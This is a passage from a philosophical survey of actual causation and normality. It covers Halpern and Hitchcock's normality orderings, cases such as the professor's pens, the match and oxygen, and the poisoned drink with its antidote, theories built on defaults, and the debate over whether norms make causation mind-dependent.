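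Hitchcock's own example is harder. Two bodyguards want people to think they have foiled an assassination. The first puts a harmless antidote in the victim's drink. The second, once he is sure the antidote is there, adds poison that he would not have added otherwise. The victim drinks the mixture and lives. Many people deny that the antidote caused him to survive, since it also led to the only threat to his life. Others say it did, and many have no clear view.

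With the same letters as before, the equations are N = 1 − G and S = max(G, N). If we leave out the variable for the backup's readiness, the equations for the assassin with a backup have the same form, B = 1 − A and D = max(A, B). The first bodyguard's antidote corresponds to the assassin's poison, and the absence of poison from the drink corresponds to the backup's poison. To show that the assassin caused the death, we held fixed that the backup did nothing and took away the assassin's poison. If we likewise hold fixed that the drink is poisoned and take away the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival. This argument sets only the candidate cause to a non-actual value, so a ban on far-fetched contingencies would not block it.

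For the problem of disagreement, Halpern and Hitchcock use a story about flowers. A homeowner goes on vacation, the weather is hot and dry, her neighbor does not water her flowers, and they die. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbor waters the flowers and D be 1 if they die. Then D = H × (1 − W), and the flowers would have lived if either H or W had been different. Philosophers who accept all of this have defended four positions on omissions like the neighbor's:

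- Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are ever causes. The heat killed the flowers and the neighbor did not.
- David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer hold that such omissions are genuine causes.
- Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give them a secondary causal status.
- Sarah McGrath holds that it depends on whether the neighbor was supposed to water the flowers.

### A ranking of situations

Halpern and Hitchcock address both problems by adding a normality ordering over situations, written ⪰, to the causal model's variables and equations. The result is called an extended causal model. A situation is any assignment of values to the endogenous variables, including one that violates the equations, such as lightning and a dropped match in a dry forest with no fire. The expression s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′. If s′ ⪰ s also holds, the two are equally normal, written s ≡ s′.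 Otherwise s is strictly more normal, written s ≻ s′.

The normality ordering is a partial preorder. Every situation is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″. The ordering is partial because it may leave some pairs of situations unranked. Such pairs are not tied, since judging two situations equally normal means comparing them.

Even a small model allows a huge number of orderings. Five yes-or-no variables give 32 possible situations, and there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways to rank them from first to last without ties. In their paper on compact representations, Halpern and Hitchcock therefore build the ordering from judgments about single variables, as a lawyer might. To convict an arsonist, she would argue that nobody could have foreseen lightning, that a statute forbids fires at that time of year, and that a forest fire was to be expected from such an act. She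 would not try to rank whole situations for the jury. In simple cases, a few guidelines are enough:

- Each variable has more and less typical values, which may reflect frequency, rules or proper function. Variables typically obey their equations unless there is a reason to think otherwise.
- If some variables take more typical values in s than in s′, and none take less typical ones, then s is more normal.
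- If some variables favor s and others favor s′, the two are incomparable, unless there is a reason to give one variable more weight than another.

The normality ordering enters the definition of actual causation in two places. One is an extra clause in AC2(a), which requires that changing the candidate cause removes the effect in some situation, called the witness. The clause adds that the witness must be at least as normal as what actually happened. Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller had observed that people who imagine an outcome undone usually change something exceptional into something routine, not the reverse, and the clause makes this tendency a requirement.

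The ordering also grades whatever qualifies as a cause under the clause. A cause may have several witnesses, and its grade depends on its best witness, meaning the most normal one. Halpern and Hitchcock expect people to be more willing to call something a cause the more normal its best witness is, compared with the best witnesses for its rivals. On this account, when people call one event "the" cause, they mean the one with the highest grade.

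### The pens and the oxygen

The pen story shows how much this difference matters. Its equation was Problem = min(Professor, Assistant), where Professor and Assistant each equal 1 if that person takes a pen, and Problem equals 1 if the receptionist has a problem.

| Situation | Professor | Assistant | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Witness for the professor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
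| Witness for the assistant | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the professor's witness, he obeys the policy. That makes the witness more normal than what happened, so his taking a pen satisfies the clause. The assistant's result depends on what we count as normal for assistants. The policy permits them to take pens but doesn't require it. If taking a pen and leaving it are equally typical, the assistant's witness is exactly as normal as what happened. The assistant's act is then a cause, but it ranks below the professor's, because the professor still breaks the policy in the assistant's witness, while nobody breaks it in the professor's. In the story, however, assistants typically do take pens. If we therefore count taking a pen as more typical than leaving it, the assistant's witness is less normal than what happened, and under the clause the assistant's act was not a cause at all.

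Halpern and Hitchcock compare only the two witnesses, so the professor gets the higher grade on either description. Knobe and Fraser's results do not settle whether the clause should exclude the assistant. On average, their participants disagreed that the assistant caused the problem, but a low average could mean that they considered the assistant a minor cause or not a cause at all.

Another result favors the grading. When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose changed the story so that the professor was allowed to take a pen, the assistant's average rating rose from 2.51 to 3.53 on the 7-point scale, although nothing about the assistant had changed. The clause cannot explain this rise, because it compares the assistant's witness with what happened, and the professor takes a pen in both, whether or not he is allowed to. The grading can explain it, because the professor's witness is no longer more normal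 than the assistant's, so the professor no longer ranks above the assistant as a cause.

The grading has its own difficulty when either event alone is enough for the outcome. Suppose the motion detector from Icard and colleagues' experiments goes off if at least one person is in the room, and both Suzy and Billy are there. The only witness for either of them is the empty room, since the detector would still go off if one of them stayed. The two must therefore get the same grade, whatever the rules are. Yet when Billy breaks a rule by being there, people rate him as less of a cause, while Suzy's rating does not change. A single ranking of witnesses fits the pen story well but does not account for half of the pattern that Icard and colleagues later found.

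The theory is also limited to norms whose violations we can identify without first settling what caused what. Under the policy on pens, we can tell that Smith did something wrong before we ask what he caused. If the rule had been "don't cause problems", we would have to know whether he caused the problem to know whether he broke the rule. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this limit on their analysis.

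A match and oxygen, whose equation has the same form, work like the professor and the assistant. Writing each situation as (Match, Oxygen, Fire), the ordering is

(0, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 1, 1) ≻ (1, 0, 0).

The witness for the match is on the left, the actual situation in the middle, and the witness for the oxygen on the right. A world with no lit match is ordinary. Because a world with no oxygen is very abnormal, the clause excludes the oxygen as a cause altogether.

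This agrees with an older view in legal theory. In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people treat factors that are abnormal in the circumstances as causes, and normal ones as mere conditions. What is normal can change with the setting. If the fire breaks out in a laboratory chamber that technicians usually keep free of oxygen, a world without oxygen is no longer abnormal, and the oxygen becomes a cause. Livengood suggested to Halpern and Hitchcock that people might still pick the match as the cause in this case, because the match changes while the oxygen is simply there. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that someone who thinks so can treat the starting state of the chamber as the default, which restores the original ordering.

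### Why the antidotes drop out

In the story of the needless antidote, the actual situation is (N, G, S) = (1, 1, 1), where there is no poison, the antidote is given and the victim lives. The antidote's only witness is (0, 0, 0), where there is poison, no antidote is given and the victim dies. People do not usually put either poison or antidotes in coffee, so the typical values are N = 1 and G = 0. The actual situation is therefore more typical in its value for N and the witness in its value for G, which makes the two incomparable under the guidelines. Since the clause requires the witness to be at least as normal as the actual situation, the antidote does not count as a cause of the victim's survival.

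The theory excludes the antidote as a cause because it treats what happened and the witness as incomparable in normality. If every pair of situations had to be ranked, it could exclude the antidote only by ranking what happened above the witness. Halpern needed such a ranking in an earlier version of the theory, and he and Hitchcock find it less natural. The assassin's change of heart has the same witness, so it isn't a cause of survival either. Halpern and Hitchcock do not find this especially counterintuitive, though it means that nothing either man did caused the survival.

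The verdict also depends on treating poisoning as atypical. Some readers objected that poisoning drinks is what assassins typically do. If that made N = 0 the typical value, both variables would make the witness more normal, and the antidote would become a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that poisoning someone is morally wrong and, from the victim's point of view, unusual.

They also mention a solution without norms, which they think may be better. It adds a variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison. Neutralization never happens, so the only process through which the antidote could have had its effect did not take place. In this model the antidote is therefore not a cause, for the same reason that the backup assassin's readiness is not. So this story gives only weak support to including norms in the definition.

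That solution does not work for the conspiring bodyguards, whose antidote actually neutralized poison. The actual situation is (0, 1, 1), with poison, an antidote and a living victim, and the witness is again (0, 0, 0). If we compare the variables one at a time, the witness is more normal than the actual situation, because both include poison and the absence of an antidote is typical. The antidote therefore still counts as a cause.

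Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this by ranking the ways in which the poison could depend on the antidote. Most typically, the second bodyguard adds no poison whatever the first one does. It is less typical for him to add poison only when the antidote is there, as he actually did, and least typical for him to add it either way. In the witness, the drink contains poison but no antidote. The absence of the antidote is more typical than what happened, but the second bodyguard's behavior is less typical, because he now poisons a drink that has no antidote in it. The witness is therefore again incomparable with what happened, and the clause excludes the antidote as a cause.

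The assassin and his backup need a similar adjustment in the other direction. In the assassin's witness neither of them poisons the drink, which violates the equation that has the backup poison it if the assassin doesn't. But a backup who leaves the drink alone is behaving more normally than one who is waiting to kill, so this violation doesn't count against the witness. Both judgments are reasonable, but they don't follow from the general rule that variables typically obey their equations. Halpern and Hitchcock had to look at what each departure from the equations meant in its story. They show that one can keep the rule by adding a variable for the second bodyguard's intentions, which may be benign, deceitful or murderous.

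### Omissions, long chains and intervening villains

The same method represents all four views about the neighbor. If we write situations as (H, W, D), the actual situation is (1, 0, 1). The witness for the heat is (0, 0, 0), in which the weather is cool, and the witness for the neighbor's omission is (1, 1, 0), in which she waters the flowers.

| View of the neighbor's omission | Normality ordering |
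|---|---|
| Never a cause | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) ≻ (1, 1, 0) |
| A secondary cause | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) |
| As much a cause as the heat | (0, 0, 0) ≡ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) |
| A cause only if she had a duty | (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) if and only if she had one |

Each ordering has consequences that its defenders must accept. If not acting is always more normal than acting, we need to know what counts as an omission, which is not always clear. For example, an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath may have acted or may just have failed to breathe. If the omission is as much a cause as the heat, so are the omissions of all the other neighbors, including those nobody asked to help.

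The table shows that the four views are consistent with one set of equations, but it may not describe what the philosophers disagree about. Lewis thought that normality had nothing to do with whether an omission is a cause, so his view did not depend on watering a neighbor's flowers being especially normal. Beebee and Moore deny that omissions cause anything, which is also a claim about causation rather than about what usually happens. A theory that can match any of the four verdicts also gains no support from matching one, unless there are independent grounds for the normality ordering. Halpern and Hitchcock say they aim for a flexible framework, and they leave psychologists and philosophers to work out which norms do and should affect causal judgments. But they insist that one can defend or criticize an ordering with reasons.

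The grading applies to long causal chains too. In one example, someone lights a match near a cask of rum on a ship. The rum catches fire and the ship burns. The insurer, Lloyd's, suffers a large loss, and a ruined executive there kills himself. The suicide depends on the match only because the match was near rum, the rum was near other flammable material, Lloyd's insured the ship and the executive was already unstable. A witness for the match must keep all these unusual conditions. A witness for the financial loss needs only the executive's instability, so it can be much more normal, and the loss gets a higher grade as a cause of the suicide. A cause can therefore weaken along a chain, at a rate that depends on how unusual the conditions are, not on the number of steps.

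A legal example shows where grading falls short. Anne negligently spills gasoline, and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne's negligence as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he acted maliciously. Halpern and Hitchcock rank malice as less typical than Anne's negligence, and Bob's failure to notice the gasoline as more typical. Anne therefore gets a higher causal grade than the careless Bob and a lower one than the malicious Bob. But her witness, in which she spills nothing, is more normal than what happened in both versions, so she satisfies the clause in both. When Bob is malicious, the theory only lowers Anne's grade, whereas the law does not count her as a cause at all.

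### Theories that use defaults instead

Other theorists get many of the same results without ranking whole situations, by using a simpler distinction between a variable's default value and its deviant values. Hall (2007) looks for dependence in a reduction, a simplified version of the situation in which every variable either keeps its actual value or returns to its default. In the dry forest, removing the match gives a reduction in which the fire depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. In the needless antidote case, the absence of poison is both actual and the default. No reduction contains poison, so the victim's survival never depends on the antidote.

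Hitchcock uses defaults to decide when to trust the but-for test. He takes a system's default to be roughly the state it will stay in if nothing interferes with it. A living person stays alive by default, although he notes that a physiologist, who sees how much work that takes, might treat death as the default. He then looks at the network made up of the candidate cause, the effect and every variable on a path between them, leaving everything else as it actually was. The network is self-contained if each variable in it takes its default value whenever all the variables in the network that directly affect it take theirs. Hitchcock argues that people's judgments closely follow the but-for test in self-contained networks.

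Without the needless antidote, the victim is still alive, which is the default. The network is self-contained and survival doesn't depend on the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause. Without the match in the dry forest, the lightning still starts a fire, which is a deviant outcome. That network is not self-contained, so the but-for test can't decide whether the match is a cause, and Hitchcock instead uses a definition like Halpern and Pearl's, which counts it as one. The two poisoning plots differ in the same way. Without the first bodyguard's antidote, the second bodyguard adds no poison and everything returns to its default, but without the assassin's poison, the backup acts.

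When an effect depends on something in a network that is not self-contained, Hitchcock calls the dependence parasitic. For example, a bodyguard's failure to give an antidote and the victim's normal digestion each make a difference to the victim's death only because someone else has poisoned him. Hitchcock does not say whether parasitic dependence is causation. He also discusses a case that his test seems to get wrong, in which two bodyguards each put enough antidote into poisoned coffee. The networks are self-contained and the victim's survival depends on neither antidote, so neither bodyguard counts as having saved him. Hitchcock suggests that a more detailed model would credit whichever antidote went in first.

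Peter Menzies gives normality a larger role than Halpern and Hitchcock do. He takes the default to be the way a system would develop if nothing disturbed it, and this default helps determine which counterfactuals are true. For Halpern and Hitchcock, the equations determine every counterfactual before the normality ordering is applied. If norms are subjective, then on Menzies's account both dependence and actual causation could be subjective.

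Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, makes the list of defaults part of the causal model. He starts from a relation he calls production, in which an unbroken process carries deviant states from cause to effect, as when one neuron makes a second fire, which makes a third fire. He then weakens this relation just enough that adding or removing an inessential variable never changes the verdict, and identifies the result with causation. One of his examples has the same structure as the bodyguards' plot, but without the deceit. A boulder comes loose above a hiker, who sees it coming, jumps aside and lives. The boulder did not cause him to survive, although the story can be modeled with the same equations as an ordinary case of preemption. Only the defaults differ: the effect is deviant in the preemption case and a default in the hiker's. Gallow adds that no theory of this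 kind is complete until it explains independently which values are defaults. For the simple neuron networks in his own examples, he assumes only that resting is the default and firing is deviant.

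## In what senses would norms make causation subjective?

Every theory that builds normality or defaults into causation has to say where they come from. On Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, whether an assistant caused a shortage of pens can depend on a department's policy, and the policy exists only because people adopted it. McDonald argues that anyone who accepts such a theory gives up the idea that actual causation is real, meaning that whether one event caused another has nothing to do with how anyone thinks or talks. The argument runs as follows:

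1. Whether one event actually caused another depends partly on norms.
2. Those norms are mind-dependent, or, where several norms apply, only people's interests can settle which of them counts.
3. Therefore, actual causation is mind-dependent.

Theorists who define causation without norms reject premise 1. Halpern and Hitchcock accept the conclusion but deny that it threatens the objectivity of causation in general. Later sections discuss both responses. Premise 2 comes first because there are different kinds of norms, and a statistical norm, such as how often a die shows a six, does not seem to depend on anyone's opinion.

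Some causes are mental events, such as Professor Smith's decision to take a pen, but the argument is about a different kind of subjectivity. McDonald notes that a relation can be independent of minds even if the things it relates are not. For example, one thought can come before another whatever anybody believes about their order.

### Five different worries

Halpern and Hitchcock expect many readers to object that norms make causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague, and each of these objections has a different source.

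| Charge | Reason for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | People may disagree about what is normal, and there may be no fact that settles the matter | Two people who disagree about whether a lie was wrong also disagree about whether it caused a quarrel |
| Socially constructed | Some norms exist only because a society or institution adopted them | The policy that professors must buy their own pens |
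| Value-laden | Moral norms incorporate values | Poisoning a drink counts as abnormal because it is wrong |
| Context-dependent | Norms can conflict, and the conversation then has to determine which one applies | Taking a pen is normal for a professor if people are discussing habits, but not if they are discussing rules |
| Vague | Normality comes in degrees | No exact amount of rain separates a normal spring from an abnormally dry one |

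None of these charges implies all the others. The pen policy is socially constructed, but a professor who sincerely believes that it lets him take pens is wrong. Someone can also report the policy without sharing the values behind it. If moral realists are right that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks, a norm against poisoning is value-laden but neither subjective nor socially constructed. What counts as a normal temperature depends on whether people are talking about July or January, but not on anyone's values. A drought has vague boundaries even though rainfall is a physical quantity. A gambler's private belief that red comes up 60 percent of the time is subjective but precise, and it need not involve values or social rules or change from one conversation to the next.

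Of the five charges, only subjectivity and social construction are forms of mind-dependence in themselves. If a norm is subjective, two observers can reach different verdicts without either being mistaken. A socially constructed norm is created by a group of people but may be the same for every observer. The other three charges imply mind-dependence only with a further assumption, such as that values are just attitudes.

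### Disagreement and relativity

Halpern and Hitchcock introduce the charge of subjectivity by saying that people might disagree about what is typical or normal. Disagreement alone does little to show subjectivity, since people also disagree about matters of fact. Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, describes a dispute over deaths of migrants in the central Mediterranean, which rose between 2015 and 2016. Frontex, the European border agency, argued that rescue missions near the Libyan coast had contributed to the increase, because the prospect of rescue let smugglers use more dangerous boats and encouraged more people to attempt the crossing. Researchers at Forensic Oceanography, a group based at Goldsmiths in London, criticized this account. Fischer thinks their criticism is most naturally read as an attack on Frontex's causal model. If so, the two sides disagree about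 what would have happened with fewer rescue missions, which is a question of fact even if the answer is hard to find.

Disagreement about causes is evidence of subjectivity only when people agree on the equations and on what happened, and no further fact could show that one of them has the wrong norm. Fischer suspects that people who judge causes differently often have different models in mind, so disagreements of this kind may be less common than they seem.

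Being relative is also different from depending on minds. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometers an hour relative to the track. She has a speed only relative to something, but both facts would hold even if nobody had ever thought about them. Causation could likewise hold only relative to a set of alternatives, as McDonald believes, and still be independent of minds.

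Bebb (2021), in *A New Normal for Accounts of Causation*, draws a related distinction between two views that philosophers often run together. According to contrastivism, a causal claim has extra places for alternatives, as in "his taking a pen *rather than leaving it* caused the problem." According to contextualism, the same causal sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another. Bebb argues that contrastivism, but not contextualism, is compatible with causation being a natural relation that exists in the world. McDonald would dispute the claim that contextualism is incompatible with this. On her view, a conversation helps determine what a causal sentence is about, but only by selecting one of many causal relations, all of which hold regardless of the conversation.

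So to establish that causation is subjective, a critic has to show both that it is relative to norms and that those norms, or the choice among them, depend on people.

### When norms conflict

The second half of premise 2, about the choice among norms, rests mainly on a point that Blanchard and Schaffer make in *Cause without Default* (2017) and that McDonald takes up. One event can satisfy one norm and break another, even though both plausibly apply to it. It might be statistically normal but morally abnormal, or common in one group and rare in another.

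The pen story is a case of this kind. In Knobe and Fraser's version, assistants and professors both typically take pens. Suppose we rank situations only by what people typically do. It would be unusual for the professor to leave his pen on the desk, so that situation is not at least as normal as what happened, and Halpern and Hitchcock's extra clause prevents it from showing that he was a cause. The same goes for the assistant, so neither of them caused the problem. If we rank situations by the policy instead, the professor did cause it, even though the equations and events are the same.

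McDonald considers two ways to deal with such conflicts and thinks that neither makes causation independent of minds. The first is to find a principle that always picks out a single relevant set of norms, but she replies that any such principle will have to draw on our interests and purposes. The second is to say that causation holds relative to a set of norms, so that the professor was a cause relative to the policy and not relative to people's habits. But people made the policy, so a causal relation that holds relative to it is not entirely independent of minds.

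The first reply is not conclusive as it stands. We could adopt a fixed principle, such as that a rule always outranks a habit, and apply it without consulting anyone's interests in the particular case. But we would have to explain why this principle is correct and its opposite is not. It is hard to see how we could do that without appealing to the uses people have for causal claims, such as deciding whom to hold responsible.

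Blanchard and Schaffer also complain that defaults are nearly a free parameter, which gives the theorist "leeway to hand-write the result she wants." Halpern and Hitchcock can fairly reply that people have to give reasons for their defaults, as lawyers do. But that reply doesn't refute premise 2, because people can also give good and bad reasons for parking regulations, which are mind-dependent.

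Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, objects that normality orderings predict conflicting intuitions in cases where people's causal judgments are firm. The professor may be an example. His act was both common and forbidden, so if both norms mattered equally, readers should have been torn about whether he caused the problem. On average, they agreed that he did. Readers evidently give the rule priority over the habit. A psychologist can use that priority to predict their answers, but a realist about causation needs it to come from somewhere other than readers' minds.

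### Frequencies and functions

A defender of normative theories could still avoid the conclusion by using only norms that don't depend on what people think. The most obvious candidates are frequencies, which Halpern and Hitchcock call "arguably" objective. For example, anyone who watches the receptionist's desk for long enough can count how often people take pens.

To turn a count into a norm, however, we have to choose a reference class, which is the group of cases we count. Suppose professors in general take a pen on 70 of every 100 visits to the desk, but Smith has taken one on only 2 of his last 100. When he took one on Monday, he did something common for professors but rare for him. Both frequencies are objective, but neither determines which reference class we should use.

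In Bebb's example, the choice of reference class decides whether an uncontroversial scientific claim is true. At noon the sun shines on some plants, and this causes them to photosynthesize. Nothing here is abnormal, so a theory that requires a departure from the normal state of things identifies no cause and no effect, and the claim seems false. Bebb replies that when people seriously ask about photosynthesis, they also consider all the matter that does not photosynthesize and all the places and times without sunlight. Compared with those, sunlight and photosynthesis are both unusual, and the claim is true. The theory then gives the right answer, but only because somebody's question has changed the reference class.

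Frequencies also fail to separate the professor from the assistant, since both typically take pens. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose varied whether the particular person in the story typically took pens. People were *more* inclined to call him a cause if he did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if people simply pick out the unusual event. Sytsma and his colleagues concluded that people were judging moral responsibility. Bebb, who wants to keep norms in the concept of causation, suggests that readers see a person who always takes pens as selfish and one who rarely does as considerate. On his explanation, it would be more normal, morally speaking, for the selfish person to leave the pens alone. But then the causal judgment depends on a moral norm, and the frequency matters only as evidence of character.

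Rules can't easily be reduced to frequencies. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that people often substitute one kind of norm for another. Because people often reason badly with statistics, they may predict what someone will do from what he is supposed to do. A rule would then be a rough guide to an objective fact about behavior. But the substitution can go badly wrong. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that less than a hundred years ago, schools often forced left-handed students to write with their right hands, as if it were wrong to do what most people don't. And in the pen story, readers know the rule is a poor guide to behavior, because they are told that professors take pens, but they still judge the professor by the rule.

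Proper function looks more promising, because it is both a standard and, at least sometimes, a fact of nature. A heart that pumps too little blood is not working as it is supposed to, although this is not a moral failing. According to one well-known account in the philosophy of biology, pumping blood is the heart's function because natural selection favored hearts for doing it. If so, hearts had this function before anyone thought about them.

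In Hitchcock and Knobe's story about the short circuit, the black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red wire is not, presumably because somebody designed the machine that way. An engineer could confirm this from the plans, so it isn't a matter of opinion. But unlike the function of a heart, it is mind-dependent, because the same wires would have had different functions if the designer had intended something else. The pen story is even less like the case of the heart. Perhaps the function of the pens is to serve the assistants and not the professors, but they have this function only because the department decided on it.

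### What happens if nothing interferes

The strongest candidate for an objective default is how something behaves when left alone. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, starts from Newton's laws of motion. By the first law, a body stays at rest or keeps moving at the same speed and in the same direction unless a force acts on it. The second law determines how a force changes its motion. In *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor*, Maudlin calls laws "quasi-Newtonian" if one part describes undisturbed behavior and another describes what produces departures from it.

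Laws of this kind make causes easy to find. Suppose that Newton's laws hold and that particles exert forces on each other only within an angstrom, a ten-billionth of a meter. Particle P is at rest and then starts to move, and only particle Q has come within an angstrom of it. We can conclude that the collision with Q caused P to move, even if the surrounding space is full of devices that would have fired another particle at P had Q missed. The default in this argument, that P stays at rest, comes from a law of nature and does not depend on what anybody approves of or expects.

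People can even be wrong about defaults of this sort. Hitchcock notes that if Aristotle's physics were true, the default velocity of a body would be zero, because a body would come to rest unless something kept it moving. In Newton's physics, the default is whatever velocity the body already had. Physicists discovered that the Aristotelian default was mistaken, which would make little sense if defaults were only a matter of attitude. Such defaults also don't have to favor good outcomes. In a model of the biblical story in which Jesus raises Lazarus from the dead, Hitchcock takes the default to be that Lazarus stays dead, because he was already dead when the day began.

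But not all laws supply defaults. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square on a grid is occupied or empty, and fixed rules determine its next state from its own present state and those of its eight neighbors. An occupied square has no natural tendency to stay occupied or to become empty. Maudlin says that, at the fundamental level, the cause of a square's state is the whole three-by-three block around it one step earlier, or the five-by-five block two steps earlier. He thinks the actual laws of physics are probably not quasi-Newtonian either. If so, there may be little more to say in physics about an event's cause than that it was everything in the past from which a signal could have reached the event. That would include both the match and the oxygen, along with much else.

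Most everyday defaults therefore come from rougher generalizations, such as that windows stay whole and living bodies stay alive unless something happens to them. These generalizations depend on how we divide a situation into parts. In an example from Michael McDermott, someone catches a ball flying toward a brick wall with a window behind it. When asked whether the catch prevented the ball from hitting the window, nearly everyone first says no, because the wall would have stopped it. McDermott then points out that the catcher and the wall together kept the ball from hitting the window, and asks which of them did it. Nearly everyone now says the catcher, because the wall contributed nothing.

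Maudlin thinks both answers are legitimate. If we treat the window and the wall as a single thing, a protected window, the ball was never a threat to it and there was nothing to prevent. If we treat the window separately, the ball was a threat and the catch removed it. When a second catcher stands where the wall was, people readily credit the first catcher, presumably because it is odd to think of a window and a person as one system. Yet in both stories the window would have survived without the catch, however we divide up the situation.

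There are objective limits on how to make this division. If windows often shattered for no reason, "windows stay whole unless something hits them" would be an unreliable generalization and a poor source of defaults. In McDermott's case, though, both divisions rest on reliable generalizations. Maudlin accepts that the complete physical situation may not determine everyday causal judgments. This only partly supports the second half of premise 2. A causal claim that includes the division, such as "given that we count the wall as part of the window's protection, the catch prevented nothing," is relative to that division, but its truth doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Interests become relevant when someone says, without specifying a division, that the catch did or did not prevent the ball from hitting the window.

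Gallow (2022), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, offers several rough signs that a state is a default: it persists if left alone, we naturally describe it by saying that nothing happened, and people tend to imagine it when they suppose that some event did not take place. The signs usually agree. Unlike persistence, the last sign is a fact about people, so defaults would be mind-dependent if it defined them, but Gallow offers it only as a help in recognizing them. When a switch selects which of two circuits lights a lamp, each position of the switch persists if nobody touches it, so neither is more of a default than the other. But an assassin's doing nothing is more of a default than his poisoning a drink. Gallow can use this difference to distinguish the two cases without appealing to any rule or value, even though their equations have the same form.

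Undisturbed behavior also distinguishes the match from the oxygen, because lighting a match is a change and the oxygen was there all along. It does not distinguish the professor from the assistant in the pen case. The pens stay on the desk until someone picks them up, and Hitchcock's rule of thumb is that actions requiring voluntary bodily movement count as deviant. The professor and the assistant made the same movement, so both of their actions count as deviant.

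A theorist who allows only objective norms therefore can't reproduce the ordinary verdict on the pens, that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's clause, frequencies imply that neither person caused it, and undisturbed behavior gives no reason to treat them differently. To reach the ordinary verdict, the theorist needs the policy or something else that people created. So Premise 2 is true of the norms that matter in this story, though it is false of some others.

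A causal verdict can depend on norms without being up to whoever is judging. The receptionist had emailed the policy round, and even a visitor who thought it silly would have to admit that it forbade Smith to take a pen. If the policy were the only relevant norm, causation would depend on what the department had decided, not on the observer's opinion of it. But the observer's interests matter if they determine whether to judge Smith by the policy or by what professors usually do.

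### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers accept that actual causation is mind-dependent and do not see this as a problem. Bebb defends this position at length in his thesis, without trying to make normality objective. On his account, how normal a situation is depends on how close it is to both the average and the ideal, so values play some part in every causal judgment, though in some contexts a very small one.

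He calls the main complaint against this view the Natural Relation Objection, and ranks it as the weakest of the four he considers. Its proponents argue that people ordinarily think of causation as an objective feature of the world that we discover by investigation, and that we lose something valuable if we give up this idea. For example, on Bebb's account, forest rangers investigating a fire can't truly say that oxygen caused it. The objector will say that this hides the fact that the fire depended on the oxygen just as much as on the lightning.

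Bebb answers that the rangers can already state this fact by saying that there would have been no fire without oxygen. Statements of counterfactual dependence describe how events are connected without singling any out. If "cause" only described this dependence, the word would add nothing. Bebb thinks it adds "curated causal knowledge," a selection from the many things on which an effect depended. Rangers who learn that lightning caused the fire know to put up a lightning rod. Visitors from Venus who want to avoid such fires at home would learn more from being told that oxygen caused it, since they could make sure that no oxygen is present when lightning strikes. Bebb does not think that all the value of this knowledge lies in showing people where to intervene, since some of it may be worth having for its own sake.

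Bebb's opponents could agree that we need to select causes, but look to science for a way to do so without norms. An astronomer explaining why Mercury's orbit is so eccentric doesn't mention everything the orbit depends on, yet she doesn't seem to consult norms. Bebb replies that scientists' interests also guide their selections. They choose what to study according to their interests, and in an experiment they vary one factor while controlling the others. The astronomer will also adapt her explanation to her audience. This is true, but it shows only that interests influence which causes scientists look for and mention. Another planet's gravity affects Mercury's orbit whether or not the astronomer mentions it.

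Bebb's own view goes further, because he thinks context affects which causal statements are true and not only which are worth making. He recognizes that this raises a problem, since a ranger who insists that oxygen caused the fire may draw everyone's attention to places without oxygen and so make his own statement true. Bebb answers that one ranger can't do this alone, because the rangers want to know why this fire started where and when it did, and oxygen doesn't explain that. On his account, the rangers can make the statement true only together, by changing the subject to how fires work in general.

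## Can actual causation be defined without norms?

The argument for subjectivity rests on the premise that norms help determine whether one event actually caused another. Anyone who wants a definition without norms has to explain why people blame the shortage of pens on the professor alone, and why they judge the match and the needless antidote differently although the two cases have the same equations. One explanation may not be enough for both, because the receptionist's problem depended on the assistant as much as on the professor, whereas the victim's survival did not depend on the antidote.

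### Every condition is a cause

An old answer to the cases of the pens and the oxygen is that everything an effect depended on is a cause, and people mention only the causes that interest them. In Mill's example, from 1843, a man eats a certain dish and dies. People say the dish killed him, but he might not have died without his particular constitution, his state of health and perhaps even the state of the air. Mill thought the dish stands out because eating it was an event, while the other conditions were lasting states, but he did not think this made it the whole cause.

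Lewis likewise wanted to define what makes something one of the causes of an event, and left it to others to explain how we choose among them. Ned Hall calls this the egalitarian sense of "cause", in which a full list of the causes of a forest fire includes the oxygen and the dry wood. Such lists get very long: Bebb and Beebee write in *Causal selection and egalitarianism* that, on this view, the causes of an email include the author clicking "send", the electricity in the laptop, the oxygen in the room, the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion.

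Nobody would mention the lion, but a statement can be true and still be odd or misleading. If every student passed an exam, "Some of the students passed" is true, but many people would object because it suggests that others failed. "The assistant caused the problem" may similarly mislead by suggesting that the assistant is the person to talk to about the pens. This would also explain why some of the children answered "both" before the experimenters asked them to pick one cause.

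Most experiments can't confirm this explanation because, as Bebb and Beebee point out, agreement ratings are poorly suited to separating what people think is false from what they think is inappropriate to say. The wording also varies between "caused", "was a cause of" and "was the cause of". A better test might be to ask people whether the assistant's taking a pen was one of several causes of the problem. If the low ratings arise because the claim seems inappropriate to say rather than false, most people should say yes.

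An egalitarian can also treat the ratings as mistakes. David Rose found that people's causal judgments about nonliving things were related to whether they accepted statements such as "the Earth is alive", and it is reasonable to call that influence an error. The influence of blame is harder to classify, because identifying the psychological process behind it doesn't tell us whether it is a mistake. It is a mistake if causation has nothing to do with norms, but if norms are part of the concept, people who let blame affect their causal judgments may be using the concept correctly.

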